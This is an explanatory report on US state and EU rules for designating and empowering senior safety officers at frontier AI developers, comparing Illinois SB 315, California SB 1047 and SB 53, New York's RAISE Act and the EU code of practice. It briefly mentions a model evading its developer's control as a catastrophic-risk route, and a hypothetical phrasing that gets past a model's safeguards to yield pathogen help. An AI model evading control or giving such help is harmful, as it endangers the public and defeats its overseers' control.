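# Legal requirements for senior safety officers with real authority in AI companies

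## What does it mean to designate and empower a safety officer?

The phrase "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" comes from Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* of July 2026, which regulates companies that develop the most capable AI models. Starting in 2028, the largest of these companies must hire an outside auditor every year to assess, among other things, the senior people whom the company has made responsible for implementing its safety rules. The term "safety officer" covers all such people, whatever their title, including chief risk officers and heads of safety.

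A company designates a safety officer when it formally assigns the responsibility to an identified person or post, for instance in a board resolution or a published policy. It empowers that person by giving them the powers, resources and protection that the job needs. The Illinois Act's list of definitions includes neither word, so companies and auditors have to work out the meaning themselves. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins predicts that auditors will look for clear lines of accountability and for staff with "the authority and resources" to carry out their responsibilities. This client alert is not legally binding, but its reading is the natural one.

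An officer with the power to halt a release may go five years without using it, perhaps because nothing went wrong or because she expected to be punished if she did. Assessing a company therefore involves three separate questions: whether it has designated an officer, whether she has the necessary powers, and whether she has used them.

### The terms in the law

The Illinois Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor. According to Latham & Watkins, the thresholds in California and New York are materially identical.

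Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about by one of these routes:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
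- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. The officer's responsibilities under the Act are therefore limited. They do not cover a biased hiring tool, for example, even if other laws do.

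The officer mostly implements the company's own frontier AI framework, a published document that sets out how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Under the Illinois Act, the framework must cover, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house, and which internal governance practices ensure this happens. The commitments in the framework bind the company. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

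Internal controls are the procedures, roles and checks a company uses to make sure its people follow its rules. Latham & Watkins lists some that an AI developer might have: a formally designated chief AI safety officer, oversight of catastrophic risk by the board or one of its committees, written escalation procedures for incidents, and periodic reviews of compliance with the framework. Auditors judge both a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if people followed it, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether people followed it over a given period.

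An independent audit is a compliance check by an outside party with no financial interest in the company. In Illinois, the developer may not have a financial interest in the auditor either, and the fee may not depend on the findings. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, though it does not require audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an audit firm may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the preceding 12 months, so a safety officer who left in January could not audit her old department that June.

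### The six powers

The Illinois Act does not list what empowering a safety officer involves. The working list in this section has six entries and draws on corporate practice, especially the rules that protect internal auditors, the employees who check a company's work on behalf of its board.

1. Access to information. The officer can read raw test results, incident logs and release plans without the product team's permission. An officer who lacks this power gets a two-page summary and does not know that the worst test runs are missing from it. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites this as a known weakness of risk departments: their staff may not realise that they see only what the business side chooses to show them.

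2. A route to the board. The officer can put her view to the directors in her own words. Otherwise her warning goes to the chief executive, and the board reads it, if at all, as one line in an appendix.

3. The right to stop or delay work, or stop authority for short. It can cover the training of a model, its internal use or its release, and it may come with a stated override (say, that the chief executive can lift a halt in writing). Where it is missing, the officer objects at the launch meeting, someone minutes the objection, and the launch goes ahead on the planned day.

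4. Staff, budget and compute. Testing a large model takes specialists and a lot of computing time, for which the product teams compete. An officer may have every right to order a new test and no chips to run it on.

5. Independence from product targets. If half of the officer's bonus depends on shipping by the end of the quarter, she pays for every delay out of her own pocket. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a provision on this. Its signatories, Kodama and Chen write, must keep risk staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly.

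6. Protection from removal. Without it, the chief executive can move the officer to "special projects" a month after she delays a release, and her successor will draw the obvious lesson. Whistleblower law gives partial cover. California and Illinois both forbid retaliation against risk staff who report serious dangers or violations through the protected channels. But those rules protect disclosures. An officer who lost her post after withholding a signature would probably have to show that her reports, and not her refusal, were the reason.

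The officer's powers depend on one another. The authority to stop a release is of little use if the officer learns about problems only afterward, and an officer without protection from removal may be fired after using it once.

### Advising, deciding and overseeing

An adviser gives a view that the recipient may set aside. A decision-maker gives an answer that binds the company unless it is overridden. An overseer checks how others advised and decided and can call them to account, but does not make the individual decisions.

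The verbs in a company's procedures show better than job titles whether a safety officer advises, decides or oversees. If the launch team must "consult" the officer, she advises. If the launch cannot proceed without her signature, she decides. If she receives a quarterly report on all launches, she oversees. Stop authority is a one-sided power to decide, because its holder can block a launch but usually cannot order one, so someone else must still want the release and be accountable for it.

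Combining these functions in one person can leave the officer reviewing their own decisions. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for internal audit, holds that nobody can give independent assurance about work they are responsible for, or recently were. For example, an officer who decided on a release in March should not be the one to certify in April that the company handled the release well.

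### The three lines model

Many companies separate these functions using the three lines model. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is a specialist risk function that supports, monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks both and reports to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) illustrates the difference between the second and third lines: the chief risk officer reports to the board on the level of risk, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust those reports.

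Schuett suggests that the first line in an AI company would range from the research leads and product managers in charge of individual projects to executives such as the chief technology officer. Under the IIA's 2020 text, the first line remains responsible for managing risk, however large the second-line risk department grows. The IIA replaced that text in July 2026, but *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure stayed the same.

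The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and is now common practice in much of business. Schuett cites a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% reported having it, including 96% of those at financial institutions. At the end of 2022, he found no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it, although the technology companies seemed to have internal audit functions.

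The three lines model is popular, but that is weak evidence that it works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics he cites say that second-line staff are too close to the people who make the profits, or lack the expertise to challenge them. He also quotes a complaint about shared responsibility: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Designating one officer partly addresses this last complaint but not the first two, which are matters of empowerment.

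### Where the officer could sit

Suppose the head of research also holds the safety post. She sits in the first line, knows the model thoroughly, already controls staff and compute, and may even decide on releases. But she is also responsible for meeting the launch date, and nobody outside the project is left to challenge her.

A chief risk officer in the second line has more distance. The IIA accepts that such officers may report directly to the board, and notes that regulators sometimes require it. But it says second-line roles remain part of management and are "never fully independent" of it, whatever the reporting lines. The IIA describes second-line work as expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, and doesn't list a right to halt a product. In Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary by a seller of risk-management software, the first line makes decisions and the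 second line improves their quality. A second-line safety officer is thus an adviser by default, and a company that wants her to have the authority to halt a product must grant it expressly.

Internal audit has the best protection of all. Under the IIA's model, the board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves and resources the audit plan, and meets the executive without management present. Internal auditors also have unrestricted access to people and data. Internal audit therefore has most of the six powers, but it doesn't make management decisions, because an audit chief who could block a release would later have to audit her own decision. The role also fits the Illinois phrase poorly, since that phrase concerns people responsible for implementation.

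A director or a board committee could also hold the final say. Directors can overrule the chief executive, and nobody below them can. But they meet rarely and depend on what others report to them, so a board is better suited to appeals and overrides than to daily work.

The second line seems to best fit the job the Illinois phrase describes, provided the officer also has some audit-style protections and explicit stop authority. This is still a compromise, because an officer who can block a release shares responsibility for the releases she allows.

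### A test result two days before release

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, each plan to release a new model on Thursday. On Tuesday afternoon, a tester at each company reports that one way of phrasing requests gets past the model's safeguards in 9 of 30 attempts and produces expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen. Both companies have promised in their frameworks not to release a model with that capability until the safeguards hold up in testing. The result is troubling but inconclusive, because each tester made only 30 attempts and used an older version of the safety filter.

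Alder has a chief AI safety officer, who is named on its website and reports to the head of product. The test result goes to the product team, and she hears of it from a colleague on Wednesday morning. She asks for the transcripts and gets a summary with the words "known issue, fix in progress". She asks for a second test on the current filter, but the product team has booked all the computing time until the launch. She emails the head of product to recommend waiting a week. He decides that the company can update the filter after the release, and ships on Thursday. The directors learn of the result two months later. The head of product might equally have agreed to wait, as plenty of managers would. His caution would then have protected the public, and the officer's post would have made no difference beyond her email recommending the delay.

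At Birch the officer reports to the chief executive and has a direct line to the board's risk committee, and only that committee can remove her. Her pay does not depend on launches. The tester's alert reaches her and the product team at the same time, and she reads the transcripts that evening. On Wednesday morning she puts a hold on the release and has her own staff run 300 attempts against the current filter, using computing time that the company reserves for her. The head of product objects that a competitor is launching on Friday. He may be right about what the company would lose by waiting, and he can take his case to the chief executive.

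If the safeguards fail in 2 of the 300 attempts in the second test, and the officer judges that this meets the framework's standard, she lifts the hold in writing and the model ships on Thursday. If they fail in 80, the hold stays unless the chief executive overrides it, which he must do in writing, with reasons, and with a copy to the risk committee the same day. If he does, Birch releases the same flawed model as Alder, but the directors know about it that evening and can still reverse his decision.

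Neither company left itself much time. According to Kodama and Chen, the European code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before its release. When Birch sets its next launch date, its officer could use her powers to ask for that time.

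## What do US state laws say?

As of October 2026, no US state clearly requires an AI developer to have a safety officer, so Alder could probably abolish its post without breaking a state law.

State lawmakers have twice passed a requirement for AI companies to appoint senior safety officers. California's legislature did so in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. New York's governor signed a similar requirement in December 2025, but amendments in March 2026 appear to have removed it. Illinois later adopted the audit clause from California's vetoed bill without the requirement to appoint officers. From 2028, outside auditors in Illinois will assess these officers, although the Illinois Act does not expressly require companies to appoint them.

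### SB 1047, the vetoed California bill

The wording goes back to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047. The Assembly passed it on August 28, 2024, and the Senate a day later. The bill applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or fine-tuned such a model on a large scale. Before training began, the developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol, the forerunner of today's frontier AI framework.

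Section 22603(a)(4) required the developer to ensure that its people carried out the protocol as written, "including by designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance" among employees and contractors. The developer could take other steps as well, but it had to designate these personnel. Because the duty applied before initial training, the officer would have been in place before the model existed.

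The clause called for monitoring and reporting on implementation but did not specify who would receive the reports, how senior the designated people had to be, or whether the company had to publish their names. It also gave these people no powers.

The bill came close to requiring stop authority but did not assign it to anyone. A developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training of a model and switching off every copy under the developer's control. Its protocol had to describe in detail when it would do so. The bill also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. However, the company could have left the shutdown decision to the chief executive and given the safety officer no say in it.

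The bill mentioned empowerment only in its audit clause, section 22603(e)(4)(C). From January 2026, a developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report had to include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of ...". The auditor would therefore have judged whether the senior post, which a separate clause created, carried real authority.

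Auditors would also have had to follow regulations from California's Government Operations Agency, which could have specified what empowerment involves. Auditors under the Illinois Act must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but neither the Act nor any agency rule under it specifies which powers they should look for.

Section 22603(f) of SB 1047 also required the chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance and send it to the state's attorney general. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's first commercial or public use. Each statement had to assess the harm that the model could cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent that harm even if everyone followed it.

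The bill did not require the signatory to be the safety officer. A chief technology officer usually belongs to the first line, so the person signing might well have been the person who wanted the launch. The bill partly addressed this by requiring the signatory to describe how they had checked compliance, including the materials they reviewed and the tests behind their statement, so an executive who had read only a two-page summary would have had to disclose that.

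Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million in computing power to train, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The fines applied only when a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that merely failed to designate an officer would probably have faced a court order and legal costs instead. The bill's penalty section set fines for auditors, but none for the designated officer or the signatory personally.

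Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public a false sense of security, and was not based on empirical analysis of the technology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reprints long passages of his veto message, which contain no objection to designating senior staff. That clause seems to have failed because of his objections to the rest of the bill.

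### What SB 53 kept

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. SB 53, California's second attempt, followed the report's recommendations and relied mainly on transparency. Developers would explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risk, but the state would not prescribe their methods.

By July 2025, the bill no longer included the duty to designate. The version then before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed nine things a developer's safety protocol had to describe, including testing, cybersecurity and incident response. According to the committee's summary, none concerned senior personnel or internal governance.

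The bill briefly included an audit clause that summer. On July 16 its author agreed to add yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The committee then approved the bill 9 to 0 despite renewed objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The committee described the audits as checks on whether a developer followed its own protocol, and did not mention senior personnel. The clause might have led auditors to a safety officer if the protocol gave her a role, but it does not seem to have revived debate about how much authority she should have.

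Lawmakers had removed the audits from the bill by the next hearing, on September 11. In its second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the committee explained that a series of changes had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The same changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists two rounds of amendments, on September 2 and September 5, between the addition of the audits and the September 11 hearing, so lawmakers must have removed the clause in one of them.

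The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry associations, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade bodies opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. The committee did not record which of them had asked for the audits to be removed.

The bill also lost two smaller requirements that are relevant to the safety officer. The July version would have required a developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to publish its reasoning and how it made the decision. Outsiders could then have seen whether anyone responsible for safety had taken part. The bill's author had also agreed to make developers disclose whether they could fully shut down a model. The committee's September summary of the bill includes neither requirement.

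The September text also added a requirement that a developer's framework describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", meaning the safety processes in the rest of the framework. SB 53 has nothing else on the subject, and this requirement is much weaker than the duty in SB 1047. A company could satisfy it by describing a safety officer with a veto, but probably also by describing a committee that meets every quarter or by stating that each project lead is responsible for the risks of her own project.

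California Governor Gavin Newsom approved *SB 53* on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as narrower than SB 1047, with fewer obligations for developers. SB 53 does not require an audit or a yearly statement of compliance signed by an executive.

### New York's duty, signed and then amended

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. The legislature passed it in June 2025. The following month, the California committee compared it with SB 53 and found that arguably the most significant difference was that New York's bill included independent audits, which California's did not yet have. The committee also noted that New York's bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations.

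The version of the Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to designate senior people responsible for compliance. New York has for years had a similar requirement for banks and insurers, which must appoint a cybersecurity officer. But Hochul signed the Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it early in 2026, as is common in the state.

The March 2026 amendments brought New York's law close to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York requires no independent audits and has no whistleblower provisions. The amendments also appear to have removed the duty to designate a responsible officer. As in California, a developer describes its internal governance practices and decides whether they include such an officer. The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation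 and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York requires developers to file points of contact with the state, but these contacts are not responsible officers. Illinois has a similar rule. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement there that names a first, second and third contact. The first contact is responsible for receiving inquiries about the Illinois Act from government bodies, which a junior lawyer could do without having seen a test result. Illinois also keeps the contacts' details off its public list of developers.

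A developer that fails to file in Illinois faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state can therefore penalize a company for having no contact for official correspondence, but it is much less clear whether it can do so when nobody is in charge of safety.

### What Illinois enacted

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes it as modeled on the California and New York bills. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the substantive obligations begin only in 2028, including the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

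Two provisions of the Act concern the people in charge. Section 10(a)(9) uses SB 53's wording to make internal governance practices one of the ten subjects that the framework must cover. Section 10(d)(2)(C), which comes from SB 1047, requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, particularly its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for such implementation". The clause covers implementation by the company, its employees and its contractors. The Act has no equivalent to SB 1047's requirement, in section 22603(a)(4), that the developer designate those people.

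The words "such implementation" were added to the Illinois bill late. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 11, still used California's wording, "responsible for ensuring compliance". Eight days later she filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) with the new phrase, and the final Act kept it.

The second amendment also delayed the first audits from 2027 to 2028. Instead of listing "any identified instances of noncompliance", the auditor would describe "material deviations" and judge whether the developer had "substantially complied". But the amendment also added a requirement that auditors have demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer. The new wording on senior personnel may have been part of the loosening of the audit rules, or it may be careless drafting. Neither amendment gives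 reasons.

### What does "such implementation" mean?

"Such" should refer to something the reader has already met. But the audit subsection does not mention implementation before this point, so the reader has to look further back.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) takes the phrase to mean implementation of the developer's frontier AI framework. The text supports this reading. Before the audit clause, the word "implementation" last appears in section 10(a)(9), where the practices must ensure "implementation of these processes". Those processes are the contents of the framework. A later subsection also forbids misleading statements about the developer's implementation of its framework.

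"Such" could also refer to "internal controls", the nearest candidate in the sentence, in which case the clause might concern the people who run those controls. Or it could still refer to compliance with all of section 10, as it did on May 11. The end of the clause suggests this reading, because it still mentions the developer's employees and contractors, as the compliance wording did. Latham & Watkins avoids the problem by paraphrasing the clause as "responsible for implementation", without "such".

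DLA Piper's reading is probably the best one, but the choice of reading can affect which executives an auditor assesses. For instance, section 10(e), rather than the framework, requires a large developer to send the state a quarterly summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models in-house. If one executive runs the framework and another is responsible for these summaries, an auditor who follows DLA Piper would assess the first executive and might ignore the second. An auditor who reads the clause as covering all of section 10 would assess both. A company can avoid the question by making one officer responsible for the framework and the rest of section 10.

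The change may also affect what kind of officer auditors expect to find. Someone responsible for ensuring that others comply needs some independence from them, and usually the authority to refuse them, which describes a second-line officer. Someone responsible for implementation could be a head of research who runs the safety tests for her own project. The enacted wording fits her better than the Californian wording did, although the auditor must still assess whether the company has empowered her.

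### Does Illinois require a company to designate anyone?

The law can reasonably be read to require developers to designate senior personnel. The auditor must assess the developer's "designation and empowerment" of these people, which assumes that the developer has designated someone. If designation were optional, the auditor could have nothing to assess on this point. The framework must also describe practices that ensure it is implemented, and it is hard to see how a company with thousands of employees could ensure this without putting someone in charge.

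The argument against an implied duty to designate a senior safety officer is stronger. The audit clause sets out what the auditor must report and requires the developer only to hire the auditor and cooperate. SB 1047 had both an audit clause and an express duty to designate. Illinois copied the audit clause almost word for word but left out the duty, although New York had signed a version of that duty into law only months earlier. A court would probably hesitate to infer a duty that the legislature had left out.

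The penalty section points the same way. Section 25 lists the failures that can lead to a fine:

- failing to publish or send a document that meets the Act's requirements;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework;
- failing to have the independent audit done;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with the company's own framework.

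Failing to designate a safety officer is not on the list. The attorney general could argue that a framework that omits internal governance does not meet the Act's requirements, and would probably be right. But a framework that describes a committee instead of an officer would be harder to challenge.

So if Alder had no safety officer, its auditor would have to report that. Alder would then have to publish the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The finding would be embarrassing, and investors, insurers and journalists might act on it, but it would not lead to a fine by itself.

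Section 17 could weaken even this. It lets a developer satisfy the Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. The federal rules must require independent audits of how the developer assesses catastrophic risk and reports incidents, but Section 17 does not list internal controls or senior personnel among the subjects to be audited. The audits must be "substantially equivalent" to those in Illinois, and the agency could insist that they therefore assess empowerment. If it did not, a company could comply through the federal rules without anyone having to check whether its safety officer had any power.

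### How a framework can make a role binding

State law can still make a safety officer's powers enforceable if the company writes them into its framework. The Illinois Act requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. California's SB 53 uses the same verbs, though the committee's July 2025 summary of the bill did not yet include "comply with".

Suppose Birch's framework gives its safety officer the right to hold a release, and only the chief executive may lift a hold, in writing. If the head of product ships a model during a hold, Birch violates the Act by breaking its own framework, even though no Illinois statute gave the officer this power. The Illinois attorney general can then sue Birch for up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if it has violated the Act before, without having to show that the model hurt anyone.

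Alder's framework, by contrast, might state that "senior leaders consider safety input before each release". The head of product can comply by reading his safety officer's email, considering it for a minute and then shipping the model. The law therefore exposes Birch, but not Alder, to a fine, even though Birch has the better arrangement. A cautious company lawyer will notice this when she edits the draft framework.

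SB 1047 addressed this problem by requiring the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. The later laws only require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. Illinois partly makes up for this through the auditor's assessment of empowerment, which applies whether the framework is precise or vague, but California has no provision that does so.

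A company can also change its framework. Illinois and California require it to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but they don't require advance notice. Birch could remove the officer's right to hold releases on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the change four weeks later. It would probably not have broken its framework, but it would have to defend the timing in public, and in Illinois to its next auditor, which might deter it.

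Both states forbid a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or carries out its framework. If a company announces that its safety officer has the final say on releases, but the chief executive has overruled her three times that year, the company could be fined for the announcement. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The rule gives companies a reason to describe the role accurately, but a company could comply by accurately describing an officer with no power.

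### Who is liable, and what protects the officer?

Under the Act that Illinois passed, fines apply to large frontier developers, not to their safety officers. The amount depends on how serious the violation is. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and members of the public cannot sue under the Act.

The fines are small for these companies. The $3 million maximum is about 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest developers. A fine for breaking the framework might therefore matter mostly as a public finding that the company broke its promises. Fines for several violations could add up, but the fine for ignoring a single hold would be less than the cost of a week's delay at many AI companies.

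The Illinois Act does not require a senior executive to vouch for compliance either. SB 1047 would have required a chief technology officer to sign a compliance statement every year and explain how she had checked compliance. The Illinois audit clause requires only the signature of the lead auditor, who certifies the results. Executives could still be liable under other laws, such as fraud laws, because the Act leaves other legal duties in place.

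The state laws also give the officer few of the six powers. None of them mentions her budget, her pay or her right to stop work. Illinois does provide a limited route to the board. Companies there must let staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An executive accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it. A safety officer who could not get onto the board's agenda could use this channel, but a quarterly summary would arrive too late for a release only days away.

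SB 1047's whistleblower section expressly counted corporate officers as employees, so a chief safety officer could have gone to the attorney general with the same protection as a junior tester. The Illinois Act is less clear. It protects employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety officer should normally qualify, but a company might dispute this if she sat on the board or worked under a consulting contract.

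### California's 2026 laws on auditors

The two laws on AI auditors that California passed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, do not appear to require developers to designate a safety officer or give her particular powers. They may still affect her career, because a rule bars recent staff from auditing work they were responsible for.

California still requires no audits, so a developer that operates in both states will probably have its safety officer assessed because of Illinois law. California regulators will also be able to read the published report.

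The table compares the laws on the points that matter for a safety officer. "Signature" means a yearly statement of compliance that a senior executive must sign.

| Law | Duty to designate | Test of empowerment | Audit | Signature | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Yes, before training begins | Yes, by the auditor | Yearly from 2026 | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | Vetoed in September 2024 |
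| California SB 53 (2025) | No; the framework describes "internal governance practices" | No | No; lawmakers dropped a plan for audits from 2030 | No | Signed September 29, 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Yes, by the California committee's account of the bill | No | Amended in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Apparently not; developers file points of contact | No | No | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
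| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Not expressly, and probably not by implication | Yes, by the auditor | Yearly from 2028 | No; only the lead auditor signs | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Apparently not | Apparently not | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | Apparently not | Passed in September 2026 |

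## What do the EU and national governments ask for?

The European Union comes closer than any US state to asking for a safety executive who is independent of the product teams. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one, but signing the code is voluntary, and signatories may organise themselves differently. In the United States, a draft federal bill repeats the phrase "designation and empowerment", and six technology companies have promised the White House an internal team and a board committee to oversee their safety controls. Neither the bill nor the promise requires a company to appoint a safety officer.

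### How the EU code divides responsibility

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". This means a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike the Illinois definition, this one has no threshold of deaths or property damage, so the people responsible for systemic risk have a wider job.

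Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out ten commitments that a company can follow to meet these duties. Commitment 8 concerns the people in charge. Its first part, Measure 8.1, requires a signatory to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. There are at least four responsibilities to assign:

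- oversight of the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk;
- ownership, which means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents;
- support and monitoring of the risk processes;
- assurance, which means telling the board or another independent body whether the processes are adequate.

The company must divide these responsibilities among its board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors, in a way that suits its structure. The result closely resembles the three lines model with the board on top.

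Measure 8.1 describes one arrangement that the code presumes to be good enough. A board committee, or an independent body such as a council, handles oversight. The executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks, and delegate narrower responsibilities to the managers of particular projects. At least one other executive supports and monitors the risk processes and conducts risk assessments. A head of internal audit or someone similar provides assurance to the board.

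### Does the code require a separate safety executive?

Measure 8.1 does not strictly require a separate executive for monitoring. Signatories are presumed to comply if they adopt a specified arrangement, which includes such an executive. Under that arrangement, this person "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or other core business that may produce systemic risk. A signatory that gives the monitoring job to its head of research loses the presumption but does not automatically break the measure.

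The company would still have to defend its choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. That could be difficult, because signatories are supposed to interpret every measure in the code in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a head of research who monitors her own projects is checking her own work. Most signatories will probably find it easier to have a separate executive than to defend not having one.

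Samwald and colleagues give "a Chief Risk Officer or a Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" as examples of who could hold the monitoring role. Rank matters more than title, because the executive has to belong to the part of the management body that sets the company's strategy and runs it from day to day. A vice president at a large company may well sit below that level, so their second example fits their own definition poorly.

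Small and mid-sized companies need only one person in executive management to support and monitor the risk processes, and for them the code does not repeat the ban on combining this job with research or product work.

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company whose safety officer reports to the head of product, signed the code. The ban on combining roles would not affect its officer, because she doesn't run product development. Alder would have to bring her into top management to qualify for the presumption. But Measure 8.1 does not specify whom she reports to, so Alder could promote her and keep the head of product as her boss. She might well have the same trouble getting the transcripts after the promotion.

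### Who can stop a model under the code?

The code requires a company to stop if a model's systemic risks are unacceptable, but it doesn't give any particular person the right to stop the company. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria from its own framework. If they aren't, it must first reduce them and, where necessary, withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

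The chief executive could make this decision against the advice of the monitoring executive, who can only advise unless the company gives her the power to decide.

Before or at release, the company normally has to send the AI Office a report on the model, including a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and a description of how it decided to proceed. The AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late from a company acting in good faith, but the company must still send the justification and description without delay. It must also keep track of its "key decisions" on systemic risk so that it can show them to the AI Office on request.

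Alder's head of product would therefore have had to explain the decision to ship on Thursday, but he might have left out the officer's email. The description must cover whether outside parties, including independent evaluators, influenced the decision, but the code doesn't expressly require it to cover whether the company's own safety executive agreed. A regulator who wanted to know would have to request the records.

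As in Illinois, a company can create stop authority by writing it into its framework. The code requires the framework to describe who is responsible for the risk processes, and the company to carry out what the framework describes. If Birch, the company whose officer can hold a release, later took that right away from the officer, it would have to give the AI Office the new framework, unredacted, within five business days of approving it, with a changelog explaining how and why it had changed. Illinois and California allow 30 days, but their rule has the advantage that the public also sees the change.

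### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 is the firmest part of Commitment 8. The company's management bodies must ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk get appropriate resources, which must include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. These four are a minimum, because the code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, and applies its definitions to other forms of the same word, such as "include".

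The code sets no amounts for "appropriate" resources, such as a share of a company's chips reserved for safety testing, so the term is open to dispute. But Alder could hardly call its officer's resources appropriate, since it denied her both the transcripts and the computing time for a second test. The AI Office might also notice the shortfall, because the report on each model must describe the access and resources that the internal evaluation teams had.

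Measure 8.3 is softer, requiring companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. It lists seven example indicators, including leaders who explain the framework to staff, open communication and challenge of decisions about risk, anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that staff use and managers act on.

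Another indicator is that staff who assess risk have enough independence, and the right incentives, to discourage excessive risk-taking and produce unbiased assessments. Kodama and Chen describe this as something signatories must do, but the code lists it as a sign of a healthy culture. Under the code, a company could pay its safety executive a bonus tied to launches and still argue, though weakly, that its culture is healthy by other measures.

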